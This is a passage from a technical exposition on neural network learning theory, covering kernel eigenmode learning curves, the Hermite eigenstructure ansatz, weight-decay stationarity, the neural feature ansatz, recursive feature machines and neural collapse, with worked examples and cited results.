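where the $a_i$ are the kernel regression coefficients. Someone who knew the starting weights and the training set could therefore calculate every final weight. But g itself depends on the starting weights, so the same data would give a different list of changes for each random start. In a very wide network, the function that these changes produce is much more predictable than the changes themselves.

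### What determines the test error

A kernel splits into eigenmodes as a covariance matrix does, except that each eigenmode is a function of the input. If φ is an eigenmode with strength λ, averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over the data gives λφ(x). Any target is a weighted sum of these functions, plus any part the kernel can't represent. Let $v_i^2$ be the share of the target's variance in eigenmode i.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the average test error separately for each eigenmode. They found that kernel regression learns the stronger modes from fewer examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, put the result in a simpler form. For n training examples, one first finds the number κ that solves

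$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} + \frac{\delta}{\kappa} = n.$$

The learnability of mode i, the fraction of it that kernel regression recovers on average, is then $L_i = \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$. Without noise in the targets, the test error is approximately

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\;\sum_i (1-L_i)^2\,v_i^2 .$$

The sum contains the part of the target that kernel regression has not yet learned. The factor in front is always greater than 1 and accounts for overfitting.

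For example, take a kernel with 100 eigenmodes: one of strength 1, nine of strength 0.1 and ninety of strength 0.01. Let δ be zero, and let the whole target, with variance 1, lie in a single mode. The formulas give:

| Strength of the target's mode | Learnability, 10 examples | Test error, 10 examples | Learnability, 50 examples | Test error, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
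| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.18 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. For a target in one of the weakest modes, kernel regression trained on ten examples has a higher error than that, because it fits the pattern in those few examples with one of the stronger modes.

Before rounding, the learnabilities of all 100 modes add up to 10 with ten examples and to 50 with fifty. Simon and colleagues proved that, for every kernel, the total equals the number of examples when δ is zero and is smaller when δ is positive. A kernel that is better at learning some functions is therefore worse at learning others.

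This makes some targets impractical to learn. One is parity, which depends on whether a list of +1s and −1s has an odd or even number of +1s. A rotation-invariant kernel gives the same score when both of its inputs rotate together. For such a kernel, a huge number of other functions are at least as learnable as parity, and they use up nearly all the available learnability. For lists of 21 entries, the 2021 analysis implies that reducing the test error to a quarter of its starting value takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible lists. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant, so very wide lazy networks have the same limitation.

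The test-error formula approximates the eigenmodes as independent Gaussian variables, which they are not. Bordelon and colleagues still found excellent agreement between the formula and trained networks on artificial data. The networks included one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons and another with 500 neurons per hidden layer. The formula also matched the errors on a set of 8,000 MNIST digits.

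Two tasks can differ greatly in difficulty even when the kernel's strengths are nearly the same for both. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) compared telling 0s from 1s with telling 8s from 9s in MNIST. The strengths were very similar for both pairs, but the 0s-and-1s task had more of its target in the strongest modes, and its error fell faster as the number of examples grew.

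To find the eigenmodes, Canatar and colleagues had to compute the similarity of every pair of images and decompose the resulting table numerically. This method predicts the outcome of training without running it, but it requires the images themselves.

### The Hermite eigenstructure ansatz

In a 2025 paper on learning curves, Karkada and colleagues replaced the numerical decomposition with a formula that contains only the covariance matrix and the kernel. They call it the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution, which one then tests. The formula applies to rotation-invariant kernels, including the Gaussian kernel and the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks.

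The idea is easiest to see with one Gaussian input x with mean zero and variance γ. If the Gaussian kernel is much wider than the data, it is approximately

$$K(x,x') \approx 1 + \frac{xx'}{\sigma^2} + \frac{(xx')^2}{2\sigma^4} + \cdots,$$

where each term is much smaller than the one before. The strongest eigenmode is therefore nearly constant, and the next is nearly proportional to x. One would expect x² to follow, but eigenmodes have to be uncorrelated in the sense that the average product of any two is zero, and x² overlaps with the constant. Subtracting the overlap leaves x² − γ. Repeating this for x³ and higher powers produces the Hermite polynomials, with strengths of about 1, γ/σ², γ²/σ⁴ and so on.

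With several inputs, one first switches to the principal components and rescales each to variance 1, which gives new variables z₁, z₂ and so on. Each predicted eigenmode is a product of Hermite polynomials in these variables. If its degree in $z_i$ is $\alpha_i$, its strength is

$$\lambda_\alpha = c_{|\alpha|}\;\gamma_1^{\alpha_1}\,\gamma_2^{\alpha_2}\cdots,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the variance of the data along principal component i, which is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and |α| is the total degree. The level coefficient $c_\ell$ depends on the kernel. One finds it by expanding the kernel in powers of the inner product x·x′ for inputs of typical length. For the Gaussian kernel it is $\sigma^{-2\ell}$, apart from a factor common to all degrees.

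Suppose the covariance eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5 and σ² = 10. The level coefficients for degrees 0 to 3 are then 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The table lists the seven strongest eigenmodes, leaving out constant factors in the polynomials. Gaussian data with this kernel also has an exact solution, and the last column gives its strengths relative to the constant mode.

| Eigenmode | Calculation | Predicted strength | Exact strength |
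|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 | 0.084 |
| z₂ | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.046 |
| z₁² − 1 | 0.01 × 1² | 0.01 | 0.0070 |
| z₁z₂ | 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0038 |
| z₂² − 1 | 0.01 × 0.5² | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |
| z₁³ − 3z₁ | 0.001 × 1³ | 0.001 | 0.0006 |

The ranking is right, but the predicted strengths are too high by about 19% for z₁ and 69% for the cubic mode. A wider kernel reduces the error. With σ² = 100, the formula gives 0.01 for z₁, compared with the exact value of 0.0098. Karkada and colleagues proved that for Gaussian data the ansatz becomes exact in two limits: as the width of a Gaussian kernel grows, and as the level coefficients of an inner-product kernel fall off ever faster.

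A low degree doesn't guarantee that a function is easy to learn. If the data had a third principal component with a covariance eigenvalue of 0.05, its linear mode would have a strength of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, half that of the quadratic mode z₁² − 1. In images, where the variance differs greatly between directions, kernel regression can therefore learn a quadratic function of a strong direction before a linear function of a weak one.

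### From the covariance matrix to learning curves

The covariance matrix and the kernel are enough to rank the functions by how many examples they take to learn. Predicting the test error on a task also requires knowing how much of the target lies in each function, so covariance alone could not explain why 8s and 9s are harder to tell apart than 0s and 1s.

For Gaussian data, the coefficient of each polynomial is the average of that polynomial times the target. The coefficient of z₁ is therefore an ordinary input-output correlation, while the coefficient of z₁z₂ is the average of z₁z₂y, a higher-order statistic like the triple average that distinguished the two Gaussian datasets with identical Σ and c. The method uses only data statistics, but many of them are of higher order than pairwise correlations.

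Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap slightly and simple averages count some parts of the target more than once. Karkada and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each polynomial's overlap with the earlier ones before measuring its coefficient. They used 30,000 polynomials and 80,000 labelled examples.

This forecast requires a lot of labelled data. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that extracting a complete decomposition of the target from a given number of examples is as hard as learning the target from them. However, the coefficients don't depend on the kernel, so measuring them once is enough to predict the learning curves (the test error at each number of training examples) of many kernels.

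The tests of these predictions used three image datasets. CIFAR-5m contains over five million artificial pictures that resemble those in CIFAR-10, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-32 contains small versions of the ImageNet photographs. Some targets were artificial polynomials of the images, and others came from the real labels, such as whether an image shows a vehicle or an animal, or whether a digit is even or odd. The kernels were the Gaussian kernel, the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network, and the Laplace kernel, which resembles the Gaussian but has a sharp peak where its two inputs are equal.

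The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones. For polynomial targets, the theory also predicted the number of examples needed to bring the error down to 0.5 and how that number grows from one polynomial to the next. A calculation that assumed equal variance in every direction was clearly wrong, so the detailed shape of the covariance matrix matters.

In one comparison, the ansatz outperformed numerical decomposition of a similarity table for 25,000 images. The numerical predictions became less accurate as the training set approached that size, because a finite table distorts the weak eigenmodes. The ansatz avoids this problem by constructing the polynomials directly.

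Some of these successes depended on preparing the images. For the Laplace and neural tangent kernels, Karkada and colleagues partly evened out the variances of the principal components and rescaled every image to the same length. Without the rescaling, the Laplace predictions for real labels no longer matched.

### When the ansatz fails

Karkada and colleagues identified three conditions for the ansatz to work:

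- **The level coefficients must fall fast enough.** Each one, multiplied by the largest covariance eigenvalue, must be much smaller than the one before. For a Gaussian kernel this means a large width. When they made the kernel too narrow, the predicted strengths and eigenmodes were both wrong.
- **Some kernels need high-dimensional data.** The formula uses the kernel's values only for inputs of one typical length, so the real inputs must have similar lengths. A measure of this is the effective dimension, the squared sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It is only 1.8 for the eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. The Laplace kernel needed about 20, while the smooth Gaussian kernel also worked at low dimensions.
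- **The data must be "Gaussian enough".** The main principal components of CIFAR-10 images have nearly bell-shaped distributions. Those of SVHN are less so, those of MNIST even less, and those of a table of mushroom characteristics not at all.

The accuracy of the ansatz fell in the same order. On the mushroom data, the predicted strengths still followed the rough trend but were numerically wrong. The ansatz did better on complicated photographs than on handwritten digits, which is unusual for a theory, because a formula derived for Gaussian data benefits when many different influences combine in each principal component.

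Bordelon and colleagues accurately predicted errors on MNIST using numerically computed eigenmodes, so the failure there comes from the shortcut rather than from kernel theory in general. MNIST's covariance matrix evidently doesn't contain enough information to replace those eigenmodes. Nobody has precisely defined "Gaussian enough", so one has to check the ansatz against the real eigenmodes for each new dataset.

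### Networks that learn features

A more serious objection is that successful networks are usually not lazy. Chizat and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on CIFAR-10 in both regimes. They also listed published results for two methods that use fixed features.

| Model | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.7% |
| VGG-11, standard training | 89.7% |
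| ResNet, lazy | 56.7% |
| ResNet, standard training | 91.0% |
| Fixed features designed in advance | 82.3% |
| Random fixed features | 84.2% |

The lazy networks did much worse than the same architectures with standard training, and worse than the methods with fixed features. The comparison probably exaggerates how much laziness reduces accuracy, because the lazy networks also reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their training images, which indicates poor optimization. Chizat and colleagues cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%. Even so, a kernel that describes the lazy network that reached 61.7% can't explain how standard training reaches 89.7%.

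Feature learning also reduces the number of examples a network needs. Suppose the inputs have 100 dimensions with equal variance and the target is a quadratic function of one direction. A rotation-invariant kernel gives about 5,000 quadratic eigenmodes the same strength, so it needs thousands of examples. A network that discovers the target's direction can concentrate on it. In their 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues point to proofs that nonlinear networks can learn such targets from fewer examples than kernel methods, and conclude that linearized models are often too pessimistic. They also mention evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear, so the kernel account may fit that stage better than initial training.

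Karkada and colleagues partly answered this objection by training fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 neurons. The first layer's weight Gram matrix changed substantially to suit the target, so the networks were learning features rather than training lazily. Each network learned a single Hermite polynomial of either Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images, and the researchers measured how long the error took to fall to 0.1.

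The networks learned the polynomials in the order that the ansatz predicts, and the time to learn each one was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where λ is its predicted strength. In the lazy regime, the time was proportional to $\lambda^{-1}$, as kernel theory implies. A polynomial with a hundredth of the strength therefore takes about 100 times as long to learn in a lazy network but only about 10 times as long in a network that learns features. For networks trained on Gaussian data, the $\lambda^{-1/2}$ relation held when Karkada and colleagues varied the depth, width, learning rate, batch size and covariance.

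For linear targets, the same two exponents follow from the equations for linear networks. If a target of variance 1 is proportional to an input with variance γ, its correlation with that input is $\sqrt{\gamma}$. Without a hidden layer, the model's error decays at rate γ, so its training time is proportional to 1/γ. With a hidden layer and small starting weights, the mode grows at a rate proportional to the correlation, so the time is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. The ansatz gives linear modes a strength proportional to γ, so training time scales as that strength to the power −1 without a hidden layer and −1/2 with one. This argument doesn't cover the quadratic and cubic polynomials, for which the evidence is experimental.

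The exponent also depends on the training setup. When Karkada and colleagues scaled the output down further to strengthen feature learning, the exponent changed to about −0.4, and they suspect it would vary with other settings. Data statistics can therefore predict the order of learning, but predicting training times also requires knowing the training regime.

Each of these networks had only one polynomial to learn, whereas a real label combines many. Features that a network learns for one polynomial can make others easier to learn, and a fixed kernel can't represent this. Recursive feature machines let a kernel method adapt in a similar way by repeatedly updating the kernel using the function it has just learned.

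## The self-consistency account: relations that trained weights satisfy

Once a network that learns features has converged under training with weight decay, its weights must satisfy equations that contain its own errors or gradients. Neither the correlations in the data nor the network's initial kernel determines these weights.

### The balance under weight decay

Take one layer with weight matrix W inside a network of any kind. For a given example, let h be the layer's input and Wh its output. Let δ be the error signal, which is minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. In the last layer, with the squared error, δ is the target minus the prediction. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the average gradient step is

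$$\overline{\Delta W} = \eta\,\big(\,\overline{\delta h^\top} - \lambda W\,\big).$$

At stationarity this is zero, so

$$W = \frac{1}{\lambda}\;\overline{\delta h^\top}.$$

The trained weights are therefore a sum over the training examples, in which each example contributes its error signal δ times its input h to the layer. Both δ and h depend on the weights, including those of the other layers, so this sum is not a closed-form solution.

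A single mode of a two-layer linear network shows how much the equation determines. Suppose that the mode has strength 3, with weight a into the hidden layer and weight b out of it. The balance in the two layers requires

$$b\,(3-ab) = \lambda a, \qquad a\,(3-ab) = \lambda b .$$

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b shows that a² = b². For λ = 0.5 there are three solutions: both weights are 1.58, both are −1.58, or both are zero. The zero solution is unstable, so training from small random weights will almost never end there. The other two give the same function, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches.

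The network ends with a strength of 2.5 instead of 3 because the decay keeps pulling the weights down. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) shows more generally that constant weight decay can keep training from reaching the minimum of the original loss. The weights settle where they equal the negative of the optimizer's update divided by the decay strength, so the exact equation depends on the optimizer. The paper proposes shrinking the decay along with the learning rate. The learning signal can then fade to zero together with the decay, so the balance between them no longer gives an equation for the weights.

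### Why the updates look Hebbian

The Hebbian update for this layer is its output times its input, which averages to $W\,\overline{hh^\top}$. At stationarity, the average learning signal is λW. To see whether the two point in similar directions, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results:

$$\big\langle \lambda W,\; W\,\overline{hh^\top} \big\rangle = \lambda\;\overline{\lVert Wh\rVert^2} .$$

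This is positive unless the layer's output is always zero. Koplow and colleagues conclude that the learning signal of any rule must look at least somewhat Hebbian once it balances weight decay. They also show that the alignment stays positive without exact stationarity, as long as the imbalance between the learning signal and the decay is small enough.

In the two-input example with λ = 0.5, the weights settled at (0.625, 0.125). At these weights, the learning signal is (0.31, 0.06) and the Hebbian update is (0.69, 0.44). The two vectors are about 21 degrees apart. The model still learns by ordinary gradient descent on the error.

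Koplow and colleagues tested this on a small network with two layers of 128 neurons, which they trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. The cosine similarity between the learning signal and the Hebbian update was 0.930 in one example from the end of training with strong weight decay, and 0.051 in an example without weight decay.

They then trained fully connected networks and transformers to imitate a randomly initialized network, using several learning rules. Direct feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random connections instead of the network's own weights. The random signal comes from an untrained network that receives only the inputs, so a model that follows it can't learn the task. The table gives the average cosine similarity at convergence.

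| Model and learning rule | No decay | Decay 0.0005 | Decay 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, gradient descent | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Fully connected, direct feedback alignment | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Fully connected, random signal | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Transformer, gradient descent | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Transformer, Adam optimizer | −0.02 | 0.99 | weights shrank to zero |
| Transformer, random signal | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

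The alignment rises with weight decay in every row. With enough decay, even the random signal, a rule that learns nothing about the task, looks Hebbian. The trend also held in the second layer of fully connected networks with up to 50 million parameters, but in some larger models, several or all layers became anti-Hebbian despite strong decay. Koplow and colleagues suspect that those models had not reached stationarity, but they have no theory of when this happens.

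### Noise and Oja's rule

Noise has the opposite effect from weight decay. Take a model with a single weight w, an input that is always 1 and a target of 1. With a decay strength of 0.25, the weight settles at 0.8. The learning signal is then 0.2 and the Hebbian update 0.8, so their product is 0.16. If random noise with variance σ² shakes the weight around 0.8, the average product becomes

$$\overline{(1-w)\,w} = 0.8 - (0.64 + \sigma^2) = 0.16 - \sigma^2 .$$

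When the noise has a standard deviation σ above 0.4, the learning signal is anti-Hebbian on average. It mostly corrects the noise, so it tends to shrink the output when the output is large. The boundary between Hebbian and anti-Hebbian learning lies where the decay strength is proportional to σ², and Koplow and colleagues found a boundary of this shape in small regression networks. They had trouble reproducing the effect in classification and outside the last few layers of much larger networks. The networks that generalized best were close to neutral on average.

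If these networks were really doing Hebbian learning, training with a Hebbian rule should lead to similar weights. Koplow and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network with Oja's rule, the Hebbian rule that finds principal components, and with a version of Hebb's rule that rescales the weights. The network trained with Oja's rule performed poorly. For every version they tried, the average alignment between the Hebbian updates and the gradient approached zero.

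A Hebbian appearance late in training is therefore evidence that weight decay is balancing the learning signal. Because the equation behind it holds for whatever W training produces, it isn't evidence that the network learned by a Hebbian rule, or that we could calculate its weights from correlations.

### The neural feature ansatz

The neural feature ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, relates a layer's weights to the network's sensitivity instead of its errors. In its later, more general form it reads

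$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \Big(\,\overline{\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top}\,\Big)^{s},$$

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input, the average runs over the training data, and s is some positive power. The matrix in brackets is the AGOP. If the ansatz holds, a layer amplifies an input direction to the extent that the direction affects the final output.

The case of a single training example x shows why the ansatz might hold. Every gradient update to the first layer is then a column vector times $x^\top$. If the layer starts at zero, its output and the network's output therefore depend on the input only through its component along x, and the Gram matrix and the AGOP are both multiples of $xx^\top$. With more examples, the gradients differ from one example to the next, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz only in restricted settings, such as a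 single gradient step or networks in which only one layer trains at a time.

Most of the support is therefore experimental. In networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 tabular classification tasks with the first layer starting close to zero, the median correlation between the Gram matrix and the AGOP was above 0.85. In four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the first-layer correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998.

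The AGOP can also show which parts of an input a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 91% accuracy, but its AGOP and its first-layer weights both emphasized the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in all test photographs with one person's lips, accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing the eyes reduced it by 27 points, to slightly above chance.

### The power depends on depth

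Two-layer linear networks obey the ansatz exactly if their layers start balanced. The output is Mx with $M = W_2W_1$, so the gradient with respect to x is the same at every input and the AGOP is $M^\top M$. The conservation law for linear networks keeps the layers balanced during training, so the first layer's Gram matrix equals the square root of $M^\top M$, which is the ansatz with s = 1/2.

Tansley and colleagues extended this to L layers and found that s must be 1/L. Suppose a network multiplies one input direction by 3, so the AGOP's strength in that direction is 9. If the network has two balanced layers, each multiplies by 1.73, and the Gram matrix has strength 3, the square root of 9. If it has three, each multiplies by 1.44, and the strength is 2.08, the cube root of 9. If the layers start out of balance, weight decay gradually establishes the relation, more slowly in deeper networks.

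A similarity score of 0.9 can mean very little, because an untrained network can already reach it. In one five-layer example, the cosine similarity between the two sides was 0.915 before training and 1.000 after. The score starts high because the Gram matrix of random weights and the AGOP of a random linear network are both close to multiples of the identity.

For nonlinear networks, Tansley and colleagues give a simple counterexample. The target is the sum of the positive parts of two inputs, and a network with two ReLU neurons can represent it exactly by giving each neuron one of the inputs. If the inputs are equally likely to have any combination of signs, then

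$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{AGOP} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries of the AGOP come from the quarter of cases in which both neurons are active. No positive power of this matrix is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails even though the network fits the target perfectly. The failure is mild, because the cosine similarity between the AGOP and the identity is still 0.89. Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero makes the ansatz hold without changing the network's output, so in this example the ansatz depends on weights that don't affect the function.

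### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the conjecture with a relation they could prove. They started from the balance under weight decay and multiplied both sides by $W^\top$:

$$W^\top W = \frac{1}{\lambda}\;\overline{(W^\top\delta)\,h^\top}.$$

The vector $W^\top\delta$ is the error signal carried back to the layer's input. The relation needs no adjustable exponent and holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. This formula measures which directions of the actual inputs correlate with remaining errors, whereas the AGOP measures which directions affect the output.

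In five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two sides of this relation generally matched better at convergence than those of the ansatz. This match checks whether training had converged, since the relation must hold at an exact stationary point. The relation is much less useful earlier in training. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between its two sides stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply to nearly 1. The formula also requires weight decay, because it divides by λ.

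The theorem and the ansatz usually give similar features. Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain this for a class of kernels in which both matrices are sums over pairs of training examples. The sums contain the same terms but weight them by different measures of how similar the two examples are. On a modular addition task, the two measures were almost exactly proportional.

They also constructed a dataset on which the two relations disagree. Each input has four entries, and the target is $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. Nearly every example is the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0), and one in 100,000 is drawn from a wider range of values. At the common point, changing $x_3$ or $x_4$ alone has no effect because the other is zero, so the AGOP emphasizes the first two inputs. But fitting $x_3x_4$ requires much larger weights because its coefficient is 50 times as large, so the Gram matrix emphasizes the last two.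 In a trained network with ten hidden neurons, the cosine similarity with the Gram matrix was 0.994 for the theorem's formula and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

Such lopsided data are unusual, so the example gives little reason to distrust the ansatz on ordinary datasets, but it shows that the ansatz does not always hold. The average in the AGOP counts common inputs heavily, whereas a network that fits its data almost perfectly also needs weights for the rare inputs.

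### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned the ansatz into a learning algorithm that doesn't use a neural network or backpropagation. A recursive feature machine starts with a standard kernel and repeats three steps:

1. Fit the training data by kernel regression.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function.
3. Use the AGOP, or a power of it, to stretch the inputs along the directions that affected the predictions most. Then recompute the similarities.

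On the 121 tabular tasks, recursive feature machines reached an average accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for the same kind of kernel without feature learning and 79.4% for neural networks. They took 40 minutes in total, while the neural networks took 5 hours. Boix-Adsera and colleagues later tried a version based on their theorem. It scored 85.2%, and the AGOP version scored 85.1% in their runs, so we can't tell from these tasks which relation is closer to the truth.

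On 12 face-classification tasks, the strongest direction in the machine's feature matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with the strongest direction in the first layer of a trained network. This is better evidence than equal accuracy would be, because two methods can predict equally well from different features, but it covers only one direction in one layer.

*K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) found that recursive feature machines perform much worse than neural networks on arithmetic tasks when some training labels are wrong, the data are unbalanced, or the numbers are encoded in complicated ways. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap. The original algorithm therefore leaves out something that matters for how networks handle imperfect data.

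### Learning modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic, where pair counts don't help, is a harder test of whether the loop resembles a network's feature learning. Neural networks often show grokking on it, meaning they fit the training data early but start to answer new questions correctly only much later.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained recursive feature machines on half of all sums modulo 61. The machines fitted the training data perfectly at every iteration. Accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for about the first eight iterations, then rose quickly to 100%. The feature matrix changed steadily throughout, so the sudden jump in accuracy came from gradual feature learning.

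In the final feature matrix, the block that links the first number to the second is circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The table of months had the same symmetry, and in both cases the eigenvectors are waves. Networks trained on the four arithmetic operations developed the same pattern, once the numbers were reordered for multiplication and division. Their first-layer Gram matrices had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the square root of the AGOP.

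Mallinar and colleagues then skipped feature learning and filled the block with a random circulant matrix. An ordinary kernel with these features learned the task better than the recursive feature machine. The task's symmetry therefore determines what kind of pattern works, and the particular numbers hardly matter. One could predict the symmetry in advance, but not which circulant matrix a given training run will produce.

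The exact choice of training examples can matter much more than one would infer from any average. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained on every sum modulo 61 except those of a number with itself, such as 5 + 5. The training set had 3,660 of the 3,721 possible sums, and for each sum a + b it also contained b + a. The machine got all the held-out sums wrong. When the researchers broke the symmetry by removing one random sum from the training set, a machine with the Gaussian kernel got 98% of the held-out sums right. Removing mirrored pairs didn't help, however many they removed.

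Removing one example in 3,660 barely changes any data statistic, but it moves a particular asymmetry in the data from exactly zero to slightly above zero, and the repeated updates evidently amplify the difference. An approximate summary of this dataset would miss that change. The quadratic kernel was less sensitive and needed about 200 removals to reach 91%. The experiment used recursive feature machines, so it doesn't establish that neural networks react as strongly.

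### Neural collapse

We can sometimes predict the geometry of a classifier's last layer without running any loop. Late in training, the last hidden layer's responses to all training examples of a class often converge to a single point, the class mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means also become equal in length, and every pair forms the same angle. With K classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(K−1), or about −0.11 for ten classes. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse.

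Given such a collapse, the balance under weight decay also determines the last layer's weights up to their overall size. All examples of a class c now have the same input $\mu_c$ and therefore the same error signal $\delta_c$. If the classes are equally common, the equation for W becomes

$$W = \frac{1}{\lambda K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \delta_c\,\mu_c^\top .$$

By symmetry, each $\delta_c$ has a positive entry for the correct class and equal negative entries for all the others, and its entries add up to zero. Row k of the sum is therefore $\mu_k$ minus the average of all class means, up to a scale factor. So the weights for each class point from that average towards the mean of the class. Only a rotation and the overall scale remain unknown.

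This does predict something about trained weights, but the only fact it needs about the data is the number of classes. Ten kinds of fish and ten brands of car would give the same arrangement. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual explanation ignores the training data and most of the network. It treats the last layer's inputs as free variables that training can set to any values. That is enough to derive the final arrangement of the training examples, but not to predict where a new image will land.

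Beaglehole and colleagues looked for an explanation that involves the data. They stacked many layers, each applying the AGOP of a kernel predictor and then an untrained random layer. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the classes had nearly collapsed after 18 layers. The AGOP step reduced the spread within classes, and the random layers slightly increased it. In ordinary networks that started from small weights, most of the reduction in spread likewise came from the part of each weight matrix that the Gram matrix describes.

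Training settings also affect whether the collapsed weights appear. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) analyses an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient. If the optimizer adds weight decay to the gradient before taking the sign, a suitable learning-rate schedule leads to the collapsed weights. If it applies the decay as a separate step and there are more than two classes, certain weights that should cancel out never do. Modern optimizers often apply decay separately, so we can't assume that every classifier has the standard geometry. The geometry also differs when some classes are much more common than others.

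*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that predict numbers instead of classes, in several layers and not just the last. Weight decay was necessary for the weights to align with the features, though too much hindered learning. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) propose that the same six alignments between a layer's representations, weights and gradients underlie both neural collapse and the neural feature ansatz. Where the alignments break down, they expect power laws to relate these quantities instead.

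### Solving the relation by iteration

An equation with the unknown on both sides can sometimes be solved by guessing the answer, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result until it stops changing. A recursive feature machine applies this method to the ansatz, so it gets its features from the data without training a network. It remains to establish how much of the data the calculation needs and whether it reaches the same features as a trained network.

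For the linear case, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, studied a version that alternates between a linear fit with a penalty λ on large weights and a feature update based on the AGOP. Each step depends on the data only through the covariance matrix and the input-output correlation. For any dataset, the iteration converges to the only minimum of a particular loss.

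For whitened data, each mode evolves separately. If a mode has strength s, its learned strength f follows

$$f_{\text{new}} = \frac{s\,\sqrt{f^2+\epsilon}}{\sqrt{f^2+\epsilon}+\lambda}, \qquad \text{starting from } f = \frac{s}{1+\lambda},$$

where ε is a small number that keeps features from disappearing completely. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, a strong and a weak mode develop like this:

| Iteration | Mode with s = 3 | Mode with s = 0.3 |
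|---|---|---|
| First fit | 2.00 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 0.058 |
| Limit | 2.50 | 0.056 |

The strong mode ends at 2.5, the same value as in the two-layer linear network with a decay strength of 0.5. In that network, a mode of strength 0.3 would shrink to zero because the decay outweighs it. The iteration also approaches zero for this mode as ε gets smaller. In this example, a short calculation from pairwise statistics therefore gives the same result as training a network with a hidden layer, in that strong associations are kept and weak ones are dropped.

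*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) considers regression with a nonlinear kernel on targets that depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. Given a suitable number of examples, the first fit captures only the simpler, low-degree part of such a target, but its AGOP still identifies all the relevant directions, so the next fit can rely mainly on them.

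With a nonlinear kernel, the calculation requires the whole training set, not just Σ and c. Nobody has shown that the nonlinear iteration has a unique endpoint, and it can become unstable after finding a solution. Boix-Adsera and colleagues had to stop their version early for this reason when they ran it on a parity task.

A basic recursive feature machine also learns only one feature matrix, for the inputs. This matrix corresponds to the first layer's Gram matrix, so it doesn't determine the order of the neurons, the later layers or the attention matrices of a transformer. Beaglehole and colleagues stacked such machines, but the result then depends on the random layers in between.

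Even the input features can differ between two successful calculations. Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran the AGOP version and their own version on modular addition, training both on the same half of the sums. Both reached 100% accuracy on the other half and produced circulant patterns, but the patterns were different.

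## How much the starting weights and training settings decide

The two recursive feature machines that learned different features for modular addition had the same training data. Many sets of weights often fit the training data equally well, and something other than the data then determines which set training reaches. Developers choose some of these other factors in advance, such as the optimizer and the overall size of the starting weights, so a formula can include them. The random draw of the starting weights and the order of the examples are left to chance. Data statistics and settings can therefore predict only the properties that are the same for every draw and order.

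### One training example with many solutions

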